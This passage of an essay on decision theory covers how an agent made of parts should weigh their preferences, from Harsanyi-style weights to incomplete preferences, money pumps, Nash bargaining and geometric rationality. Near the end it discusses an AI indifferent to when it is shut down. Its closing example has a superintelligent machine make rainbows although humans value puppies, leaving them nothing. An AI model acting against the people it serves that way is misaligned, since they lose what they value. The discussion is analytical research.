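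Demski replies that rational parts would happily accept these terms. Alice put the chance of ten dry days in a row at about one in ten million, and in return for giving up cake in that case, she got more of it in the cases she thought likely. He adds that parts wouldn't bet everything if they cared enough about keeping something, and that the winners would want to look after the losers. Both are possible, but only if the utility functions already include such concerns. Alice has no such protection if she and Bob care only about the square roots of their shares.

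The reply also concerns the moment when the parts agree. After ten dry days, Alice would do better to abandon the policy if she could. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them once the bets are settled. To see when a losing party might want to quit, Desai and colleagues simulated what each party would expect at each step across the lake. On safe ice, the second party remained hopeful until the agent turned away from that party's goal, and then its expectations fell sharply. On slippery ice, the first party knew after one move that it had lost. A court can hold two companies to a contract like this, but it is less clear what would hold the parts of one person to one.

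The parts' consent also matters less if they disagree because they lack information. Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and sees no reason to change its mind. If Bob's 0.4 comes from a weather report that Alice hasn't read, she should treat his opinion as evidence, and she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the report. If they then agree on the probability, they no longer have a reason to bet.

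Even when the disagreement is genuine, their agreement to bet is as spurious as the duellists'. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from betting on the cake's colour, but the winner gets only 30 from the whole cake, while halving it gives them 40 in total. Anyone who gives red a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 would expect both of them to do better by halving it. So the argument for shifting weights is strong for two parties who are negotiating a contract and will each act on their own beliefs, but weaker for a whole that can form its own view of the facts.

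### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and his co-authors avoid the impossibility results by ignoring agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. They require the whole to be indifferent between two options when every part is, but only if the parts agree on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. They proved that this requirement holds exactly when the whole's utility function is a weighted sum of the parts' (plus a constant) and its prior is a weighted average of their priors. If the whole gives equal weight to the duellists' utilities and to their priors, it gives each man an even chance of winning and opposes the duel. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong.

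This restores a fixed utility function, but the agent will then refuse some bets that every part wants. An agent that weights Alice and Bob equally will halve the coloured cake.

Averaging beliefs causes a new problem, because the result depends on whether the whole averages before or after it sees evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each keep their earlier estimate of the chance of rain for every day, whatever the weather was the day before. If the whole averages their beliefs about the next two days and then sees rain on the first, it gives rain on the second a probability of 2/3. If it averages their beliefs only after the first day, with equal weights, it gets 0.6. To get 2/3, it would have to give Alice's beliefs twice the weight of Bob's, which is the same shift that Critch's rule makes.

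In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) requires the whole both to maximise expected utility and to update its beliefs in the standard way. He proved that, given weak unanimity and continuity conditions, the whole must combine the parts' utilities by a weighted sum and their beliefs by a geometric average. With equal weights, taking the geometric average means multiplying the two probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the two-day example, the whole then gives rain on the second day a probability of about 0.62, whether it averages or updates first.

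Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both what the whole should believe and how much each part should count, because the first is a question about evidence and the second is a question of ethics. They apply unanimity only to events whose probabilities everyone nearly agrees on, however much they disagree about other things. For example, Alice and Bob can disagree about how much rain will fall tomorrow and still both put the probability that the tenth decimal place of the amount is even at about one half. Their condition makes the whole's utility function a weighted sum but places no restriction on its beliefs. They also report that Sprumont keeps unanimity in full and accepts that the whole no longer maximises expected utility.

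Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, propose a compromise between two principles that can conflict. One is to choose whatever every part prefers, and the other is to choose whatever has the better result in every state. For the coloured cake, the first means taking the bet, while the second means halving if the whole counts Alice and Bob equally, because 40 beats 30 whatever the colour. Ceron and Vergopoulos require the whole to follow the two principles only when they agree. They score each option by a weighted average of two numbers. The first is the sum of what the parts expect by their own beliefs, and the second is what the whole expects by its own. The bet scores 54 on the first and 30 on the second, while halving scores 40 on both, so the whole takes the bet only if the first number has more than 5/12 of the weight.

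## Incomplete preferences and parts with a veto

The wholes in the last three sections mostly settled disagreements between their parts by giving each part a weight, which let them rank any two options. A whole could instead prefer one option to another only when all its parts agree, and otherwise have no ranking. Its preferences would then violate the completeness axiom. Robert Aumann, who worked out a utility theory without this axiom in 1962, thought it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the utility axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), von Neumann and Morgenstern also found it "very dubious" that treating completeness as valid was an appropriate idealisation.

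### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent has a preference gap between two options when it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The small-improvement test distinguishes a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Suppose the nurse has thought for months about whether to move for the new post or stay in her present job, and she prefers neither. The new hospital then adds £100 a year to the salary. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer to move, so if she still has no preference, she has a gap.

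An observer can apply the test to her choices. If she is willing to swap staying for moving, and also moving for staying, she prefers neither. If she then refuses to swap staying for moving plus £100, she was not indifferent. The observer needs to see several choices, because a single choice is consistent with either a gap in her preferences or indifference. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage had already discussed how hard it is to tell the two apart, and lists him with Aumann among those who deny that rationality requires completeness.

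No single utility function fits such a gap, because it would have to rate moving the same with the extra £100 as without it.

### A set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that no single function can. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that such a set exists for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms. The agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. The proof covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones.

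Suppose the nurse is sure only that her career deserves 40 to 60 per cent of the weight, and her father's care the rest. Each weight in that range gives a different utility function, but we need to check only the two ends. The table uses the scores from the first section and adds a job in a nearby town, which scores 5.5 by both standards.

| Option | Utility with 40% on career | Utility with 60% on career |
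|---|---|---|
| Stay in her present job | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Take the post and commute | 8 | 8 |
| Take the post and move | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Take a job in a nearby town | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Both functions put commuting first, so she prefers it to everything else. They rank staying and moving differently, and would still do so if moving scored 0.1 higher on both. If her beliefs have gaps as well, Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that the set has to combine probabilities with utilities.

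Keeping the independence axiom has an odd consequence here. A coin toss between staying and moving has an expected utility of 6 on both functions, so the nurse prefers the toss to the job in the nearby town. Yet she has a gap between that job and staying, and another between that job and moving, so she doesn't prefer either possible result of the toss to the job. Lederman calls the principle that forbids this Negative Dominance. He proves that it conflicts with independence when an agent has gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, and he takes this as a reason to seek a theory that drops independence. Someone who drops completeness may therefore find it harder to keep the other axioms.

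In a related puzzle, a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains a trip to Cardiff and which a trip to Bangkok. The left envelope also contains a pound. A traveller with a gap between the cities knows that, however the coin landed, she would not prefer the left envelope's contents to the right's. But the left gives her the same chance of each city plus a pound, and every function in her set ranks it higher. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left. On their view, the functions have to rank the lotteries the same way, even if they differ in how they rank every pair of results.

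### A committee whose members can each refuse

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed treating such a set of functions as a committee. He and David Lorell recall the proposal in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had wondered what utility function the world's financial markets maximise, since they seem to leave few easy profits unclaimed. He concluded that a market of traders who each maximise a utility function need not maximise one itself. A trade happens only if everyone involved accepts it, so each trader has a veto. He argued that if a system has incomplete preferences and nobody can exploit it, we can view it as a committee of this kind.

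The theorem about sets of functions describes what an agent prefers, but it doesn't determine what the agent does when the functions disagree. The committee reading adds a rule for these cases, because a committee whose members hold vetoes keeps what it already has. If the nurse's ambition and her love for her father each hold a veto, and she can't commute, she stays in her present job. If she had already moved, she would stay in the new city. Her choice depends on where she starts, so no utility function over the two jobs fits it.

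### The money pump against gaps

Now suppose the nurse doesn't give her present job this privilege and chooses freely whenever she has no preference. Call the post A, her present job B, and the post with £100 a year less pay A−. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

The new hospital offers her A. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may turn it down. The hospital then offers A−. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept. She now has the new post at a lower salary than she was first offered, and has followed a dominated strategy. But her preferences allowed each step without requiring it, whereas the traveller with circular preferences wanted every swap she made.

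The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, thinks this freedom is enough to defeat the argument. He also thinks none of the usual theorems shows that an agent risks following dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Neither Savage's theorem nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's is about such strategies. Dutch book arguments concern bets that are certain to lose money overall, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated rules but assumes complete preferences over what happens in each state.

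Rohin Shah answered with a short theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for every swap, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of swaps, then its preferences are transitive. Shah acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every swap already assumes completeness. His theorem shows that theorems about exploitation exist, but it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences is exploitable.

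Thornley's remedy for the pump is a rule against choosing any option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. The nurse has turned down A, so under this rule she must also turn down A− and stay where she is.

The rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, as long as the agent can foresee its own later choices. Suppose it passes up A in order to choose between B and C, and B is worse than A. The rule then requires C. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. In that case C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A at the start.

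In a second pump, the agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, a slightly better version of A. A committee with vetoes refuses the first swap, so it never gets A+. To avoid this, Thornley proposes that the agent compare complete plans and rule out any that is worse than another available plan. The table lists the options the agent might end up with.

| Way of choosing | Swaps: A for B, then B for A− | Swaps: A for B, then B for A+ |
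|---|---|---|
| Do anything that preferences allow at each step | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Swap only for something better (the veto rule) | A | A |
| Never take less than an option already turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Rule out any plan worse than another | A or B | B or A+ |

Only the last method avoids waste in both columns.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proves that an agent following his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, however large the decision tree. The rule combines the last two rows. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given its remaining options, and drops any that were worse than another plan available at an earlier point. The result also holds for trees with chance events, provided the agent plans in a suitable way, for example by reasoning backwards from the end.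 The agent's preferences need not be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference.

### Whether earlier offers should matter

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. His defence relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Hammond's second premise, that an agent should act at a later point in a tree as it would if the tree began there, is much the same idea.

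By separability, the nurse may accept A− once A is no longer available, because she doesn't prefer B to it. But turning down A and then taking A− is an irrational sequence. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, and since the second choice was permissible, the first must have been irrational. A rational agent therefore has to take A whenever the alternative is a later choice between B and A−. He uses this requirement to build another money pump in which the agent's preferences compel every step.

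Thornley's rule violates separability. Suppose two nurses have the same preferences, and each is choosing between her present job and the post at the lower salary. One earlier refused the post at the higher salary, while the other never had the chance. Under Thornley's rule, the first must keep her present job, but the second may take the post. In an exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson objected that the first nurse has no reason, at that point, to treat the lower salary differently. He added that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences.

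Thornley replied that he was disputing the prediction that advanced artificial agents will come to have complete preferences because they would otherwise follow dominated strategies. Such an agent can follow his rule whether or not philosophers think it should, so it need not obey separability. His interest is practical, because he hopes that an AI system with a gap in its preferences between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to use resources to influence which it gets.

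That reply answers the prediction but not what is rational. On that question, the nurse is in a better position than people who stick to plans for other reasons. The traveller with circular preferences can also escape her money pump by sticking to a plan, but at some point she has to turn down a swap she wants. The nurse never has to, because she uses her past refusal only to settle a choice that her preferences left open, and it is hard to see what she loses by doing so.

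### Whether the rule closes the gaps

Each refusal restricts what the nurse may accept later, so Thornley's rule might gradually give her complete preferences. Thornley concedes that it could, once she had turned down a wide enough range of options. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

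Petersen proves a limit on how far the gaps can close for agents that meet options they had not foreseen. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. There will always be at least as many options left that it may choose between arbitrarily as there are groups. The nurse's options don't fall into such groups, though, because she can compare commuting with both staying and moving but can't compare staying with moving.

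Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start, because once it picks a plan, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. The hyperplane argument partly supports him. If the nurse can randomise between plans, any plan that survives the rule maximises some weighted sum of the functions in her set, so an observer who watched her carry it out could attribute a single utility function to her. But nothing in her preferences favoured those weights over others in her range. If she faced the same choice again, she might pick a plan that fits different weights, and no single function can rank each plan above the other.

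### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell give a different argument, which overturns Wentworth's original conclusion about committees. He had allowed the members to trade but not to sign contracts. He and Lorell argue that if contracts are allowed, the members themselves have a reason to remove the gaps in the committee's preferences. In their example, the two of them share a pizza.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
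|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and get random offers to swap it for another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni. The two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, a change they both want.

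The obvious contract is for John to give up his veto on the first swap and David to give up his on the second. Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they start with cheese and get two offers, each with a 20 per cent chance of being mushroom, 20 per cent anchovy and 60 per cent pepperoni. They always accept the first offer, since all three are better than cheese. Under the contract, they go from mushroom to anchovy with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. David gains 2 from the first swap and loses 1 from the second, so he loses 0.04 on average and won't sign.

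The solution is to draw lots as soon as they sign, so that David has only a one-in-three chance of giving up his veto. The second swap then also has a probability of 0.04. Anchovy is as likely as it was before the contract, and a probability of 0.04 has shifted from mushroom to pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
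| Both keep their vetoes | 8% | 20% | 72% | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Both give up a veto | 4% | 12% | 84% | 2.08 | 2.72 |
| David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 4% | 20% | 76% | 2.16 | 2.56 |

Whatever the result of drawing lots, the pair's preferences now fit a utility function. If David gives up his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni behave like a tie, with mushroom below both. This is a small-scale version of the merger in the section on Harsanyi's theorem. The randomised contract maximises the sum of John's utility and twice David's, which is 7 each for anchovy and pepperoni and 4 for mushroom. Because anchovy and pepperoni tie on this sum, only the draw can determine which ranking the pair adopts.

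Wentworth and Lorell sketch a general argument but don't present it as a rigorous proof. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and has gaps between C and both of them, as in the small-improvement test. Making the agent more likely to swap B for C makes C more common, and making it more likely to swap C for A makes C less common. Some combination of these changes leaves C's frequency the same, and the net effect is to replace B with A. If no such trio exists, the agent's gaps behave like ties, and a utility function already fits its preferences.

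### What the contract requires

John and David ignore the future while they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent, though they think it could describe a system whose preferences a designer or evolution shaped in advance. Thornley argues that if the pair can look ahead while trading, they can compare complete plans and avoid the waste without a contract. If they can't, they never learn that they could have had a better pizza, so they have no motive to sign one.

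Wentworth replied that the money pumps assume agents know in advance which trades will come up, and real agents don't. Thornley answered that probabilities are enough, because the agent can treat each plan as a lottery. In the pizza example, a pair that compared the averages in the table would reject the veto rule, since the randomised policy is better for both. They wouldn't need a contract, but any efficient policy they chose would still maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, much as they would with a contract.

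John and David must also have similar expectations about the offers. In the case above, if John is certain to give up his veto, both gain as long as David's chance of giving up his is between 1/6 and 2/3. But suppose John expects mushroom to come up twice as often as pepperoni, while David expects pepperoni to come up three times as often as mushroom. Then John gains only if David is more likely than John to give up his veto, and David gains only if his own chance is less than two thirds of John's, so no contract of this form suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that they could bet on the offers instead, which would make their weights follow the evidence, as in Critch's rule.

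Even when the two agree on how often each offer will come up, they can both be wrong. If 80 per cent of the offers turned out to be pepperoni, with the rest split equally between mushroom and anchovy, the one-in-three contract would leave David slightly worse off on average than no contract. And if the swap from anchovy to pepperoni could never come up, John would gain nothing by giving up his veto. The nurse may be in a similar position. If she gets only one offer of a post, the gap in her preferences wastes nothing, and there is no second swap to compensate whichever part of her gives way.

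Markets are a rough test of the argument. If traders' vetoes cause this kind of waste, an outsider could arrange the missing contracts and keep a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists still deny that real markets act like a single maximiser. Either people are overlooking a way to make money, or such contracts often cost more to arrange than they are worth.

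## Fair bargaining against the independence axiom

Many versions of the pizza contract would leave both John and David better off. John wants David's chance of giving up his veto to be high, David wants it to be low, and the argument for signing a contract doesn't establish what it should be. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such gains. More recently Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, has argued that a rational agent with several parts should follow a similar rule, even though this violates the independence axiom.

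### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can gain by cooperating but first have to agree on how to do it. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains in utility over what each would get without an agreement. It excludes agreements that leave either person worse off than without one, because two losses could multiply to a large positive number. If David gives up his veto with probability d, his average gain from the pizza contract is 0.08 − 0.12d and John's is 0.24d − 0.04. The product is highest when d is 5/12.

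Nash's argument rests on four conditions:

1. No other available agreement is better for both parties.
2. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
3. The units in which we measure each party's utility make no difference.
4. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

The fourth condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is about which options are available, whereas the independence axiom is about mixing lotteries.

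To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can choose units so that the agreement with the highest product of gains gives each party 1. No available agreement can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1. We can therefore add imaginary options to make the available set symmetrical without including any whose gains total more than 2. By the first two conditions, the parties would agree on (1, 1) in this larger set. By the fourth, they still agree on it when we remove the imaginary options.

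Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximising the sum of their utilities would leave it with Bill. But giving it to Jack cuts Bill's gain by a seventh, from 14 to 12, and raises Jack's by a quarter, from 4 to 5. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) explains that under Nash's rule, a small transfer is an improvement if one party's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls.

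By the hyperplane argument, an efficient barter must also maximise some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The weights here are 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack, each the reciprocal of the party's gain, so whoever gains less has the larger weight. These weights result from the bargain, and a different set of goods would have produced different ones.

Critics mostly attack the fourth condition. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives a case in which adding options moves the solution from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), so the second party gets less even though all the earlier options remain. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition with one that rules this out. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have got. Baris (2012), in *Essays on Uncertainty in Public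 Economics and Cooperative Bargaining*, compares the two solutions using two travellers who find 10 gallons of water in the desert. One can carry 9 gallons and the other 3. Nash's solution gives them 7 and 3 gallons. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives them 7.5 and 2.5, so each gets five sixths of what he can carry.

### Averaging first and multiplying afterwards

Garrabrant calls his view geometric rationality. A geometrically rational agent ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of its parts' expected utilities,

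E[u₁]^p₁ × E[u₂]^p₂ × … × E[uₙ]^pₙ,

where p₁, …, pₙ are the parts' shares of influence and add up to 1. No utility may be negative. With two parts of equal influence, this is the square root of the product, so the agent ranks lotteries as Nash's rule would if zero were the no-agreement point. With only one part, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

Such an agent can prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. Suppose again that Alice and Bob want a cake and each one's utility equals their share. Giving the whole cake to either of them leaves the other with 0, so the product of their utilities is 0. A coin toss for the cake gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. An expected utility maximiser can't have this preference, but the geometric mean allows it because it averages each part's utility over chance before combining the parts. Taking logarithms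 turns the product into a sum of the logarithms of expected utilities, which isn't the expected value of any utility function.

Diamond's preference for tossing a coin to decide who gets a kidney follows in the same way, even if the patients themselves don't care about fairness. The agent also respects unanimity whenever every part's expected utility is above zero, since raising one part's without lowering another's then raises the product. The agent's preferences are still complete, transitive and continuous, because it ranks every lottery by a number that varies smoothly with the probabilities. Garrabrant gives up only one premise of Harsanyi's theorem, the requirement that the agent as a whole satisfy independence.

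### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also be offered a job in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They have agreed to go to California if the offer comes, and they need a fallback in case it doesn't. Suppose the chance of an offer is 80 per cent and their utilities are as follows, with zero for failing to agree.

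| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.48 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If California were out of the question, the couple would prefer Boston to Atlanta, by 4 to 3. With an 80 per cent chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback, by 11.48 to 8.8. The last two rows mix the same chance of California into Atlanta and into Boston, so independence requires the couple to rank them in the same order as the cities alone. They reverse that order because Bob already expects so much from California that switching the fallback from Boston to Atlanta lowers his expected utility by only 7 per cent, while it raises Alice's by 40 per cent.

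No weighted sum fits both preferences. If Alice's weight is a and Bob's is b, Boston scores higher than Atlanta only if a + 4b is more than 3a + b, so a must be less than 1.5b. With California mixed in, Atlanta scores higher only if 1.4a + 8.2b is more than a + 8.8b, so a must be more than 1.5b. If a is exactly 1.5b, both pairs tie, but the couple isn't indifferent between the options in either pair.

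With no prospect of California, the couple prefer a lottery between Atlanta and Boston to either city for certain. A 5/12 chance of Atlanta and a 7/12 chance of Boston gives a product of about 5.04. If they have an 80 per cent chance of California, no lottery between the fallback cities is better than Atlanta for certain.

### Why the couple refuses the penny trade

A preference that reverses like this looks easy to exploit. The couple chooses Atlanta as their fallback, and the offer doesn't come. A trader then offers to move them to Boston for a penny. If they considered only the two cities, they would prefer Boston and pay, even though they could have had it for free by choosing it at the start.

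Garrabrant answers that they refuse. They chose a whole policy, which was to live in Atlanta if Bob didn't get the job. The policy "Choose Atlanta, then pay a penny for Boston" was also available at the start, with a product just under 8.8, and they rejected it. An agent that picks the best complete policy and carries it out can't end up with a policy that is worse for all its parts, whatever the trader offers along the way. *On The Independence Axiom* claims more generally that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable, which is correct for agents that keep to their policies.

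The drawback is that Bob must live in Atlanta for the sake of a job he didn't get. On the day they move, he could point out that California is no longer possible and that Boston is worth 4 to him and Atlanta only 1. Alice can reply that he accepted the plan when it suited him. Both might do better if they went to Boston and Bob paid Alice to make up for it, but Garrabrant assumes the decision is too large for that.

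The couple could instead keep the independence axiom by redescribing the outcomes, as Broome does with fairness. "Boston after breaking a promise to Alice" might be worse than plain Boston. But what Bob owes Alice depends on how good his prospects were. If the chance of the offer is below 1 in 18, Boston is the fallback with the higher product, and above that Atlanta is. The description of an outcome in which the offer never came would therefore have to include how likely the offer was at the time of the promise.

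### When did they agree?

Garrabrant extends the obligation to hypothetical agreements. Suppose the couple had the offer, but it disappeared overnight before they had ever discussed a fallback. He thinks they might go to Atlanta anyway, reasoning that they would have chosen it if they had considered the question earlier. But their choice would have depended on when they bargained, and a hypothetical agreement has no date. When Bob first applied, his chance of the job may have been 5 per cent, and a couple bargaining then would have picked Boston, by 4.3 to about 4.2. After a good interview had raised his chance to 80 per cent, they would have picked Atlanta.

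Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, presents this difficulty as a dilemma. Ex-ante prioritarianism is the view that we should rank options by applying a function with diminishing returns to each person's expected well-being and adding up the results. If the function is the logarithm, this gives the same ranking as a geometric mean with equal shares. Suppose a coin decides which of two choices a household faces. After heads, it can give Alice and Bob 1 each, or give Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5. After tails, it can give them 1 each, or give Alice 0.5 and Bob 1.7. A household that considers only its current choice takes the equal option either way, because 1 × 1 is more than 1.7 × 0.5. But before the toss, a plan to take the unequal option however the coin landed would have given each of them an expected 1.1.

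The household can get the 1.1 if it judges complete plans from some point before the toss and sticks to the best one. Gustafsson objects that any choice of that point is arbitrary, because we could always have drawn the decision tree to begin further back. Starting from each agent's first choice brings back the loss if Alice makes the choice after heads and Bob makes the one after tails. Starting from the beginning of time gives no clear answer for people who might never have existed. He also finds it strange to care, once the coin has landed, about what someone could have expected before the toss.

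His objection is weakest against two people who really made a bargain, since their agreement has a date and each got something for it. It is stronger against the parts of one person. There was no actual bargain between the nurse's ambition and her love for her father, so she has to choose the moment from which to judge what its terms would have been, and different moments may favour different parts.

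Other rules for dividing gains fairly have the same problem with timing. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that an efficient rule must be utilitarian if it also meets a linearity condition, which Baris explains as the condition that nobody can gain by hurrying or delaying the agreement. Under Nash's rule, people can gain this way. Leaving lotteries aside, Bob expects 8.8 if the couple waits for news of the job before choosing a city and 8.2 if they choose now, so he has a reason to delay. Alice has a reason to hurry, because she expects 1 if they wait and 1.4 if they don't.

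The agreement also treats Bob with the job and Bob without it as a single party, whose good luck in one case makes up for his loss in the other. Garrabrant accepts that some preferences don't work like this. He imagines a person who puts two thirds of her influence behind saving the world and one third behind playing video games. An hour of her work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good, depending on which of five situations she is in. The table shows how much of her time the geometric mean assigns to work if her wish to play counts as one party across all five situations, and if it counts as a separate party in each.

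| Good done per hour | One part that wants play anywhere | Five parts, each wanting play in its own situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

In the middle column, she plays all the time in the first two situations, and this is meant to compensate for never playing in the last three. Garrabrant thinks that is a mistake for most people, who want to play in the life they actually have. Someone could make the same objection for Bob, since California doesn't compensate him for Atlanta if he cares only about the life he ends up with.

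### Bargaining once or at every decision

How many choices an agreement covers also depends on when it is made. In the example from the section on constant weights, an agent with parts A and B chooses first between giving 4 to A and giving 1 to B, and then between giving 1 to A and giving 4 to B. If the parts apply Nash's rule to each decision separately and may use lotteries, they settle the first with an even chance of each option. This gives A an expected 2 and B an expected 0.5, and their product, 1, is the highest available. In the second decision, an even chance is again best under the rule, and gives A an expected 0.5 and B an expected 2.

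| How the parts bargain | Total for A | Total for B | Product of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately over each decision | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Once over both decisions | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Each bargain is fair and efficient when considered alone, but together they leave each part 1.5 worse off. A Nash bargain gives each part a weight of one divided by its gain, so B has four times A's weight in the first decision and A has four times B's in the second. Bargaining afresh for each decision therefore lets the weights change, which wastes utility for the reason given in the earlier section.

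If the parts bargain only once, over complete policies, the weights stay fixed afterwards. The couple's policy of California if possible and Atlanta otherwise is the best available for any ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1.5 to 4.5. Someone who met them after they had agreed could therefore take them for an expected utility maximiser that gives Alice's utility twice the weight of Bob's. The observer could detect that they violate independence only by knowing what they would have agreed to if their prospects had been different. So geometric rationality is a stronger challenge to the idea that a rational whole has its weights before it knows its options than to the idea that it should keep them once it has agreed.

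But a single bargain over everything is hard to arrange. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) models two players who must divide two pies, one of which they can't divide until later. If each cares more about a different pie, they may leave the first untouched until they can divide the second, so they can trade one against the other. If they can make partial agreements, they divide some of the first pie at once and the rest later. Waiting lets them capture gains like those in the table, but they go without some of the first pie in the meantime.

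Anyone who uses bargaining to model a single mind faces the same choice. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) treat a person who is unsure which moral theory is true as a set of parts, each committed to one theory, that bargain over what to do. If the parts bargain over one decision at a time, they miss trades in which each part gives way on decisions that are less important under its theory. If they bargain over a whole life, they need to foresee the decisions in it.

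### Puppies and rainbows

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) uses Nash's rule only once. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the policy that looks best by its prior and then follow it without revising the prior. The couple does something similar when it keeps to Atlanta. Demski asks how such an agent could learn what to value, using the example of a superintelligent machine that has to find out what humans want.

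Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and the machine can tell which within three seconds of starting up. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. A universe full of the one they don't value is worth 0.

| Policy | Expected utility if humans care only about their own world | Expected utility if they care equally about both worlds |
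|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to find out what humans value and make it, so the updateless machine behaves as though it had learned. The last column covers what Demski calls "nosy neighbors", hypotheses on which people who love puppies also care about what the machine would have made if humans had loved rainbows. He argues that such values are hard to rule out. Someone who cares about every pattern in an abstract mathematical world, and not just the patterns in front of her, already has values like these. Always making puppies is then worth 90 + 90 if humans value puppies and 0 if they don't, for an average of 90. Always making rainbows averages 100, so the machine makes rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence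 that humans value puppies, and those humans get nothing.

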